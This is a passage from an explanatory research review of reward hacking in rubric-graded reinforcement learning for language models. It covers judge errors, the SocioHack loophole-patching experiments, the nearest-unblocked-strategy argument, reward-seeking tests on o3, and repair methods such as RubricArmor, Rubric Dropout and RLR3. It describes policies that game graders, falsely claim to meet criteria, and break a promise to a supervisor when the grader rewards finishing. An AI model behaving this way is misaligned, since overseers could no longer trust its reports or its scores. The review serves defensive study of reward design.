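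| The judge's error | Share of cases | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a safer painkiller and its maximum dose, and the answer gives only the name | Split the criterion in two |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the combination is dangerous, and the answer only says to avoid it | Make the judge quote the explanation |
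| Accepts a related topic in place of the specific claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks about this patient's risks, and the answer lists everyone's | Spell out what doesn't count |

The mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, throughout training, and in both medicine and science. If the policy had found one trick, the matching type of error should have grown faster than the others. The stable mix suggests that the judges have general weaknesses and that training produces more answers that trigger them.

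A penalty item is a poor fix for such errors, because the same judge has to apply it. A judge that gives credit when a response meets only half of a compound criterion can just as easily misread a penalty with two conditions. A stronger judge or a clearer criterion removes the undeserved credit directly. Penalties are better suited to faults that the rubric hardly covers, such as padding.

The stability is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because new tricks could appear and disappear within a category without changing its size. GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave out all content and describe only which requirement the judge had failed to enforce. A false claim of compliance would therefore probably have fallen under "treats something unstated as stated", along with many innocent omissions.

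Fan and Yoon give an example of a criterion that needed better wording. A patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and the answer depended on where the patient lived. A criterion that the answer "considers the patient's location" can give credit for a remark that guidelines differ between regions. Requiring the answer to ask for the location prevents this. Their system rewrites criteria this way during training and keeps a new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers. It revised 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria at least once.

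The timing of these revisions mattered as well as their wording. Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 in accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions when the rubric changed during training. A run that used the finished rubric from the start scored 9.0, little better than the untrained model's 8.8. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference fits Fan and Yoon's explanation that the revisions helped because they matched the errors the model was making at the time.

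## Repeated patching: the SocioHack experiment and the theory of incomplete rewards

A developer who notices an exploit in time still has to patch the rubric, and the model then trains against the patched version. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeated this cycle up to 100 times. They trained the model under simulated regulations, where a patch is a new rule, and new exploits kept appearing throughout training.

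### The loop and its reward

The SocioHack benchmark contains 72 simulated rule systems from fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Another 20 are fictitious regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 are the same regulations rewritten for imaginary worlds. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the regulation, the patches so far and a table of points for different outcomes, and writes a plan for scoring well without being told to look for loopholes.

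A simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and adds up the points. The policy can't see the list of actions or the rules for their consequences. It writes six plans in each iteration, and each plan earns the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it violates a patch or is malformed} \\ 0.5 + q & \text{if it complies but does not beat the best score so far} \\ 1 + q & \text{if it complies and beats that score} \end{cases}$$

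Here $q$, between 0 and 1, reflects the plan's rank by points among the compliant plans in its group. After the update, a model turns every successful exploit into a written patch, which is added to the list for the next iteration, but the table of points never changes.

Each patch therefore works as a veto, because even a compliant plan with a poor outcome earns at least 0.5, more than any plan that breaks a patch. Patches can reduce the points that every plan earns, but the best compliant plan still gets the highest $q$, so there is still an incentive to look for a better plan.

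Most runs lasted ten iterations, or 60 plans. On the real regulations, the trained model's plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed. A frozen copy of the model that read a growing list of patches reached 43%, and plain sampling from the original model, without patches, reached 54%. Reading the patches evidently didn't help the frozen model find more loopholes. Training also beat plain sampling on the fictitious regulations with planted loopholes (52% against 44%), but did worse in the imaginary worlds (52% against 61%).

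### A hundred iterations

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 iterations on five of the real regulations.

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Known amendments matched | Plans that passed in the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% | 17% |
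| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% | 0% |

On average, scores levelled off early, although two runs set their records only at iterations 36 and 50. New loopholes kept accumulating to the end. The airline run found 65 loopholes, but the real regulation had only ten known amendments, and the run matched seven of them. The remaining loopholes must be variants of one another or go beyond the historical record. Variants seem more likely, because in the shorter runs only 13% of the distinct exploits matched no known amendment.

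The paper doesn't define a pass in the last column, but it probably means that a plan complied with every patch. If so, the lists of patches had grown so long that the policy could hardly write a compliant plan, and a group of six plans that all score zero gives no training signal. Patching may have come close to stopping the exploits in these runs, but only by also ruling out nearly everything else the policy wrote. The figures cover just six plans per run, so they could also be due to chance.

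### Patches on wording and patches on mechanism

In the drug patent and credit card systems, Liu and colleagues found that many later plans scored poorly yet kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit, described in language that complied with the patches. They attribute this to many patches restricting the visible feature that had earned points without addressing why it earned them. They don't count how many patches had this fault, so the finding is based on their reading of the plans.

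The warfarin rubric from earlier shows the same difference. Suppose the policy earns the points for this patient's risk factors by listing risk factors for patients in general. A patch on wording might forbid lists of more than five risk factors, but the policy could then put the same risk factors in a paragraph. A patch on the mechanism would rewrite the criterion so that a risk factor earns credit only if the answer connects it to something the patient said. The generic list would then earn nothing in any format, if the judge applies the criterion correctly.

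Ant Group's detector for opening compliments targeted only the wording of the exploit, so putting a greeting before the compliment defeats it. Requiring the judge to quote its evidence addresses the mechanism behind the exploit, because it removes the undeserved credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also targets the mechanism, by changing how the criteria add up to a score.

Writing such a patch requires working out why the exploit was rewarded, and models do this unevenly. When Liu and colleagues asked the policy model to review the loopholes found in training, it identified only 37% as exploitative. But some of the model-written patches did address the underlying cause. In the drug patent system, where human regulators also needed several rounds, the first patches matched a reform that the US Congress passed in 2003, the next ones a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and later ones bills that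 Congress had not passed as of 2026. The models' original training data may have included this history.

### Larger penalties and restrained training

Each rule system's point table includes penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed the share of known loopholes that the policy found. Even at 20 times the normal penalty, it found most of them.

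This result doesn't necessarily contradict *Countdown-Code*, where modest penalties stopped most of the cheating on number puzzles, because the two experiments penalised and measured different things. *Countdown-Code* penalised cheating itself, while SocioHack penalises bad outcomes, so a plan that avoids those outcomes isn't penalised, however large the penalty is. SocioHack's reward also depends mostly on rank, so a larger penalty matters only if it changes the order of the plans or keeps one from setting a record. Finally, SocioHack counts a loophole as found if a single plan exploits it, while *Countdown-Code* measured how often the policy cheated, so a penalty could make an exploit much rarer without changing SocioHack's measure.

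The team also tried to restrain the training itself on three of the real regulations.

| Change to training | Known loopholes found, average |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Less random sampling (temperature 0.3) | 57% |
| More random sampling (temperature 1.5) | 80% |
| A cost for drifting from the starting model, five strengths | 67–73% |
| A term that controls how varied the outputs are, three strengths | 63–73% |
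| Resetting the trained parameters every three steps | 67% |

Only the sampling temperature made much difference. Less random sampling works by making the plans more alike, which also limits what the policy can learn from comparing them. The fall from 70% to 57% is about four loopholes out of 30, so the smaller differences may be chance.

A separate test measured how long exploits survive as patches accumulate. The team pooled exploits from several search methods, then ran five rounds, each adding a patch to close the most common remaining loophole. A model judged which exploits still worked. Exploits from reinforcement learning lasted much longer than those from an evolutionary search, which has a model combine and mutate earlier plans, although individually the two kinds needed about the same number of patches. The exploits didn't change between rounds, so the test measures how well they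 withstand patches written for other exploits, not how a policy adapts. It also favours unusual exploits, because every round targets the most common kind.

### How rubric training differs

The policy in SocioHack reads every patch, whereas a policy trained on rubrics usually sees only the user's request and learns about a new criterion through its scores. Seeing a patch's exact wording makes the patch easier both to evade and to follow. A policy that sees only scores has to produce an evasion by chance before an update can reinforce it, so evasion should take longer. It can still happen, since the policies in the CHERRL experiments found hidden bonuses with no description of them.

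SocioHack also gives the developer an unusual advantage, because it patches every successful exploit after a single iteration, while a rubric writer may not notice an exploit for hundreds of steps. But it puts the developer at a disadvantage by having a model write all the patches. SocioHack did not test whether patches written by human experts would have lasted longer.

The policy could also earn points by exploiting mistakes in how the regulations are simulated, rather than flaws in the rules themselves. To check, Liu and colleagues showed the policy model 441 pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, mostly because it preferred whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the exploits target the rules. This is only moderate evidence, since training can adapt a policy's plans to a simulator's quirks without making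 the policy better at predicting the simulator's scores.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first theorists of AI risk, predicted this pattern from general principles. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system whose best option under its goal is some behaviour $X$ that its programmers dislike. If they add a penalty $P$ to exclude $X$, the next-best option may be $X'$, the behaviour most similar to $X$ that doesn't trigger $P$. In the essay's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it plans to use cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it starts to design a new one.

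A patch can seem to work for a while in this account. The trouble returns when the system becomes more capable and new options come within its reach. The essay gives three preconditions:

- The system searches for whatever scores well, so a search that is blocked at one option can arrive at a similar one.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar options.
- The designers can't specify exactly what they value in it.

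Rubric training largely meets the first condition. GRPO reinforces whatever scores well among the answers the policy already writes, although it doesn't plan. The nearest alternative is therefore one the policy already writes often enough for the judge to reward, and it need not resemble the blocked exploit. For example, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit in their mathematics runs, the policy soon moved to a different one.

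The second and third preconditions hold for open-ended answers, which is why developers use rubrics for them. These preconditions don't hold everywhere. Arbital contrasts the real world with noughts and crosses, where a designer can check every square. The number puzzles are similarly closed, since comparing files caught every way to cheat. Patching should work best where exploits share a feature that a program can detect.

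The essay recommends restricting a system to approved categories of action, rather than allowing everything except a list of prohibitions. A rubric's positive criteria don't impose this restriction, because they list approved content but leave the policy free to add anything else. The FORK reward comes closer because it checks whether each sentence is necessary and correct.

In the comments, a critic whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul accepts the argument but doubts that it matters. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises a goal minus an improvised penalty, "because that looks totally doomed". Rubric training with penalty items is fairly close to that design, but it stops after a limited number of updates, before the score is completely maximised, so a patch may last long enough to be useful.

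### What happens when a reward omits something valuable

Economists have long studied a related problem in contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that misspecified rewards are equally unavoidable, not just a sign of poor engineering. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this idea into a mathematical model with precise conditions.

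In the model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, and true utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so past some point more of one means less of another. The machine receives a proxy goal that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and optimises it as far as possible.

Their first theorem says that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The second says when that is disastrous. Suppose that for every level $u$, the set

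$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which loosely means that moving far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

An invented example, adapted from theirs, shows how utility can rise before it falls. An answer has four equally valuable qualities: completeness, safety advice, conciseness and relevance. Its true quality is the sum of all four, but the rubric scores only the first two. None of the four can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100.

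| Stage of training | Each scored quality | Each omitted quality | Rubric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rubric score rises throughout, while true quality peaks and then drops below where it started.

The assumption that the reward omits something valuable clearly holds for rubrics like those Mahmoud and colleagues studied. The trade-off also seems at least partly real. Completeness conflicts with conciseness almost by definition, but a weak policy could in principle become both more complete and more accurate.

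*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a trade-off. It sorts the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total reward rose during training, the dimensions with the most weight improved, while some with little weight stagnated or declined. The problem is therefore broader than the theorems imply, since they concern only omitted attributes and a quality can also suffer when the rubric gives it little weight.

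Other assumptions of the theory fit rubric training less well. No training run optimises its reward completely, and a rubric of yes-or-no criteria has a maximum score, after which the pressure to optimise stops. The quality of an answer also can't fall without limit, so the theory's useful prediction is that quality peaks and then declines, not that harm is unlimited. The theory also assumes that the proxy measures its own attributes correctly, so it doesn't cover false claims of compliance, which exploit the judge's errors.

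### When repeated updating helps

The same paper also covers the case where the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the machine off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a scored one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its gains require. They also assume that $U$ is smooth and concave and that $C$ is smooth and convex.

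The proxy should then contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is the gain in true utility for each unit of the limited resource spent on attribute $i$. If the proxy values these attributes correctly, with the others held at their current levels, then improving the proxy improves true utility, as long as the state stays close to where it was. The person has to choose a new proxy before it moves too far. Repeated updating therefore guarantees improvement only if the machine changes things slowly compared with the interval between updates.

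In the example, the sensitivity of a quality at level $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, the scored qualities have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the omitted ones 0.07, so the rubric scores the right qualities. At the best point, all four sensitivities are 0.1. If training continues until the scored qualities reach 6, the omitted ones fall to 3.7. Their sensitivity is then 0.13, against 0.08 for the scored ones, so the rubric should now reward the omitted qualities, conciseness and relevance.

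In this procedure, the developer chooses the criteria again at each update rather than adding a patch for every exploit. The choice depends on what the current answers most lack, and old criteria may be dropped. DR Tulu also limits how many evolving criteria it stores, but it ranks them by how much their verdicts vary between answers, which may not match what would help users most.

These conditions are hard to meet. The developer has to know how much each quality is currently worth, which is close to knowing the true reward. Policies also aren't efficient in the required sense. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy trained on summed criteria wrote longer answers than the one trained on ProRubric and still covered less, so it gave up more conciseness than its coverage required. Speed is also a problem, because most of the CHERRL exploits spread widely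 within 100 steps of onset.

SocioHack meets the condition on frequency because it adds patches after every iteration. But it never revises the table of points, and its patches describe past exploits rather than what the answers currently lack. Its results are therefore compatible with the theorem. They show that frequent updates are not enough when the underlying reward stays the same.

### One tendency behind many exploits

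The theory so far treats each exploit as a response to a gap in the reward. Training may also give the policy a general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A policy can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any representation of a grader, whereas a reward-seeker changes its behaviour when it learns something new about what the grader rewards.

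The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, while another copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. The documents have to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because a model that learns only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

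Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents put two of those other three in conflict, how much checkpoints favored one over the other changed comparatively little.

The team then used documents about honesty. In the test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task.

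| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the effect came from documents that said the grader rewards honesty. In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

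If rubric training produces this tendency, a patch may only teach the policy a new fact about the judge. The policy would drop the penalised habit where the judge checks for it, but would remain just as ready to find the next exploit. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern about alignment training in general. They also found that models trained to cheat on coding tests became more responsive to the grader's preferences about code style, which were unrelated to the cheating. The average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

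Other work makes the idea plausible without settling it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models and found far more exploits in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which more varied training favours reward-seeking, and rubric training is varied in this sense because each prompt has its own criteria. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers could act on the cause. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour of this kind as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly similar to a general motive.

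There are also good reasons to doubt that a general tendency explains the rubric exploits. The o3 result comes from one run, and the increase was weak or mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This null result is hard to interpret because the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked on other models, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

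Most of the documented exploits also fit simpler explanations. The small Llama model needed no notion of a grader to learn to put "Tuesday" into its forest stories. Lyu and colleagues could identify the first exploit just from how often the policy wrote each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Patches also sometimes reduce exploits they did not target. In *Countdown-Code*, penalties for cheating on number puzzles also reduced cheating on programming problems that were not part of the training. Learning only what the puzzle grader checks would not explain that second reduction.

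None of the reward-seeking experiments used a policy trained on rubrics, but the same method could test whether a patch had removed a habit or only suppressed it. After a veto eliminates self-praise, a developer could fine-tune one copy of the policy on documents in which the judge now rewards self-praise and users dislike it, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse is true. If the first copy praises itself much more than the second, the policy has learned from the veto what the judge rewards, but still has the underlying tendency.

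## Alternatives to patching: repairing rubrics before training and dropping criteria at random

Developers patch a rubric after the policy has found an exploit. They can also try to make the score harder to exploit in general, by testing the rubric before training or changing how the judge applies it. The simplest approach is to guess the likely faults and write criteria against them in advance.

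### Pitfalls written by guesswork

Gunjal and colleagues' pitfall items are such guesses. A model wrote the medical rubrics with instructions to look for "things a respondent often forgets or misstates", but without any answers from the policy. Pitfalls make up 13.1% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the scientific ones.

One published question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its only pitfall penalises failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly, so the policy avoids the penalty by adding content. Most of ProRubric's failure clauses worked the same way. A pitfall for a chemistry question is closer to a true penalty item because it penalises the error of applying the solubility constants of ionic compounds to boric acid, which is covalent.

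To test the pitfall criteria, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The policy scored 37.2% both with and without them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so some of the other criteria helped.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfalls because writing them requires anticipating the policy's most common or most serious failures, which often takes human intuition and expertise. The pitfalls may have been too vague or irrelevant to penalise much. The team did not test this explanation. A HealthBench score doesn't count exploits, so the pitfalls could have prevented a few without changing the result.

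### RubricArmor: attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's flaws by attacking it instead of guessing. Their system, RubricArmor, uses one language model to write bad answers that earn full marks and another to repair the rubric until those answers lose marks.

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the capital of France, and the only thing the rubric requires is the right city. A round of attack and repair would go as follows:

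1. The attacker reads the question, the rubric and a record of earlier attempts. It writes an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and describes the defect.
2. The training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer meets every criterion.
3. A quality judge, which sees the question, the answer and the alleged defect but not the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
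4. A repair model makes the smallest change that would catch the defect. Here it adds a check on where Paris is.
5. The training judge grades the same answer again. If the answer now fails a criterion, a reviewer checks that the change caught the defect and doesn't rule out valid answers.

The next attack targets the repaired rubric. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

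In the paper's other example, the criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. The repair adds the correct definition to the criterion. This could also prevent some of the judge's errors, because the judge no longer has to supply the definition itself.

Repairs can still be too narrow. A check on the continent wouldn't catch an answer that puts Paris on the wrong river. The repair model is instructed to cover similar failures, but only the answer from the attack has to fail the new rubric.

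### Does the attack improve the rubric?

Yang and colleagues measured a rubric's quality on pairs of answers where the better one was known. They counted how often the rubric scored the better answer higher, with ties counting as half.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy over nine test sets |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Repaired against defects that a model only described | 71.7% |
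| Repaired using full-mark answers with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Refined by comparing excellent answers, as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The method in the second row is the closest to writing pitfalls in advance, and it added little. On one set of difficult chat comparisons, it was less accurate than the original rubrics (69.1% against 74.7%), perhaps because criteria aimed at imagined defects also penalised good answers. RubricArmor did better and made the rubrics only slightly longer, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of test sets.

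The team then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 prompts with each kind of static rubric. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6%, compared with 31.9% for the *Chasing the Tail* method and 30.2% for unrepaired rubrics. Some leads were very small, such as 0.3 points over the next best method on the same measure with Qwen3-4B.

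No experiment has yet compared repairing rubrics before training, as RubricArmor does, with rewriting them during training, as DR Tulu and OnlineRubrics do. Yang and colleagues argue that systems of the second kind can respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown, and that the two approaches could be combined. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate system from *EvoRubric*, argues instead that criteria must change with the policy to stay useful, so it trains the rubric writer and the policy against each other within every step.

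### The cost, and the missing check against real exploits

A successful repair round takes at least 13 model calls if the rubric starts with four criteria and the repair adds a fifth. Nine of those calls grade single criteria. But the developer runs the repair process only once per prompt, before training. The process stopped early for more than half of the prompts, after three rounds in a row without a repair. Compute use also levelled off after the third round, so many rubrics were probably never changed.

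Yang and colleagues did not check whether the simulated exploits matched those that policies later learned. Their indirect evidence is that the trained policies kept their lead when the evaluation controlled for length and style, and also improved on medical questions whose criteria were not used in training.

The match is probably imperfect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the attacks, while the policies were Qwen models. Lyu and colleagues found that the first exploit to spread depends partly on how often the policy writes it, which can't be learned from another model's attack. An attack also succeeds only if its defect does substantial harm, so an opening compliment or a few needless paragraphs would probably not count.

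The quality judge is another weak point, because it runs on the same model as the attacker and may share its blind spots. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows that the measured exploitation rate can depend heavily on the model that confirms exploits. This benchmark pairs impossible tasks with lists of claims that an answer may and may not make, then tests whether generated rubrics reward dishonest answers. For one rubric generator, with the rubrics, answers and scores held fixed, the measured rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the set-up used to confirm exploits. In RubricArmor, a judge that is too lenient would leave gaps in the rubric, while one that is too strict would trigger needless repairs.

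### Rubric Dropout: a different subset at every step

*Rubric Dropout*, from Scale AI, ignores a random share of the positive criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and scores the answers on the rest. It adds no new criteria. It uses the same subset for all 16 answers to a prompt so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

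Dropping criteria at random is an idea taken from neural networks, where randomly switching off units during training stops the network from relying on any one of them. If a policy has learned a layout that satisfies the criterion "well organised", that layout earns no reward on training steps that omit the criterion.

The paper makes the argument more precise. Let $f$ be the share of criteria dropped, $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's verdict on that criterion and the group's average. If each criterion drops out independently, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

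$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped. One answer leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion because of a stock phrase, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. Both lead by 2.5 points on average after the drop, but the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, while the second loses it only about 3% of the time.

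Dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow exploit less reliable than the reward for a broad improvement, but it doesn't lower the exploit's average reward relative to the improvement's. The researchers expect the extra noise to slow the learning of narrow exploits, but they treat this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

### What dropout changed

The team trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific rubrics and tested it on other prompts with other rubrics. Every 20 steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a reference judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the same answers. One measure is the gap between their scores, calculated as the training judge's score minus the reference judge's. A judge that is too generous by a fixed amount would produce a constant gap, so a gap that widens during training is a sign of exploitation. The other measure is the share of overclaimed criteria,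 meaning those that only the training judge credits.

Except for the best score, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and share dropped | Best reference score | Reference score | Gap in points | Overclaimed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9% |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% |
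| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8% |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced both signs of exploitation, with a much larger effect in science. It mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who saved the policy at its peak would have gained only 2.3 points from dropout in science and 0.3 in medicine. But the advantage persisted when the team extended training to two passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the decline for a few hundred steps.

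In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower reference score than dropping none, probably because too few criteria remained to cover everything that matters.

Most results come from single runs, so they may not replicate. In the only repeated setting, the smaller Qwen3-4B in medicine, dropping half the criteria raised the reference score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run of the same set-up scored 23.1.

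Rubrics often reward the same thing more than once, which weakens random dropping. A published rubric for a question about rolling a die has one criterion for a logical, step-by-step order and another for numbered sections in that order. If three criteria reward the same layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The team also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a unit. In science with Qwen3-8B, this raised the reference score by another 1.5 points and reduced overclaiming by 1.7. It also helped in the other five comparisons, although the medical result for Qwen3-4B depends on which of the two runs is used.

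### Dropout against written criteria

*Rubric Dropout* does not directly compare dropout with adding negative criteria. It objects that such criteria take effort to write, and cites the two that He and colleagues added to every rubric at Meta. The objection is weak in that case, because the same two sentences were used for all prompts, and noticing the exploit took more effort than writing them. The objection applies better to OnlineRubrics, which needs eight model comparisons for every prompt.

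They did test one alternative, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. In medicine it did worse than leaving the rubric alone, with a reference score of 27.0 and 42.2% of criteria overclaimed. The researchers suspect that it concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is currently learning to exploit. Their version left out some of POW3R's smoothing, so the original might do better. When choosing which criteria to store, DR Tulu also favours those on which answers differ, so the result may matter there too.

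Dropout and penalties should be compatible, because dropout removes only positive criteria and leaves every penalty item in place. In a long rubric, dropping half the positive points would roughly double the relative weight of each penalty, which might deter more exploits but would also make false alarms more harmful. The training rubrics in these experiments had no negative weights, so the results don't show which effect would be greater.

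### RLR3: checks by program and a judge that sees less

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a paper from Huawei, change how the judge applies each criterion. Their method, RLR3, trains models to answer questions about images. If a criterion requires a specific value, such as a number, date or label, a language model extracts that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. About 61% of the criteria in the data for training their judge were of this kind. For the rest, a language model judges the answer directly and gives no, half or full credit.

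The method also hides the correct value from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it instead of finding what the answer says. It hides the image from both the extractor and the judge, because either might work out the solution from the picture and give the answer credit for it.

In one of the paper's cases, the question is which component in a diagram of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The correct label is "Boiler". The answer describes the process at length and refers to a "main heat exchange vessel", but never names the component. An ordinary judge gave full credit because the description fitted a boiler. The extractor found no label, so the program gave zero. In another case, the answer responded to a simple question about the cheapest book with contour integrals and never named the book. Again, the judge gave full credit and the program gave zero.

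To test the design choices separately, the team built 1,000 bad answers, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often each set-up gave them undeserved credit. The adversarial answers use tricks found in a search for the judge's weaknesses, including the two just described.

| Set-up | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
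| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checks by program | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four set-ups were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested the judge only on those answers would have seen no reason to prefer RLR3.

Each choice helped a little, but the adversarial answers still received 18% undeserved credit, which leaves a lot for a policy to exploit. The weakest part is the extractor, a language model that sometimes reports a value the answer never gave. Because these answers were constructed, the audit doesn't show how often a policy would write them during training.

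Training with RLR3 raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training with a reward for the final answer alone. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the safeguards, because no run used the same rubrics with an ordinary, unrestricted judge.

### Exploits that nobody has named

The next table compares what RubricArmor, Rubric Dropout and RLR3 could do about four exploits if no one had described those exploits beforehand. The entries are based on how the methods work, because no experiment has tried all three on the same exploit.

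| Exploit | RubricArmor | Rubric Dropout | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious error that no criterion covers | Can stop it, if the attacker thinks of it and the quality judge recognises it | No effect, since no subset covers it either | No effect |
| A stock phrase or layout that satisfies one criterion | Can stop it only if the answer also fails the task badly | Makes the reward unreliable | Can stop it if the criterion asks for a definite value |
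| A false claim to have met every criterion | Might lead to criteria that are harder to satisfy with a claim | Little effect, since the claim works on any subset | Can stop it for criteria checked by program |
| Padding that picks up points on many criteria | Unlikely to count as substantial harm | Little effect, since the gain is broad | Stops only answers over a length limit |

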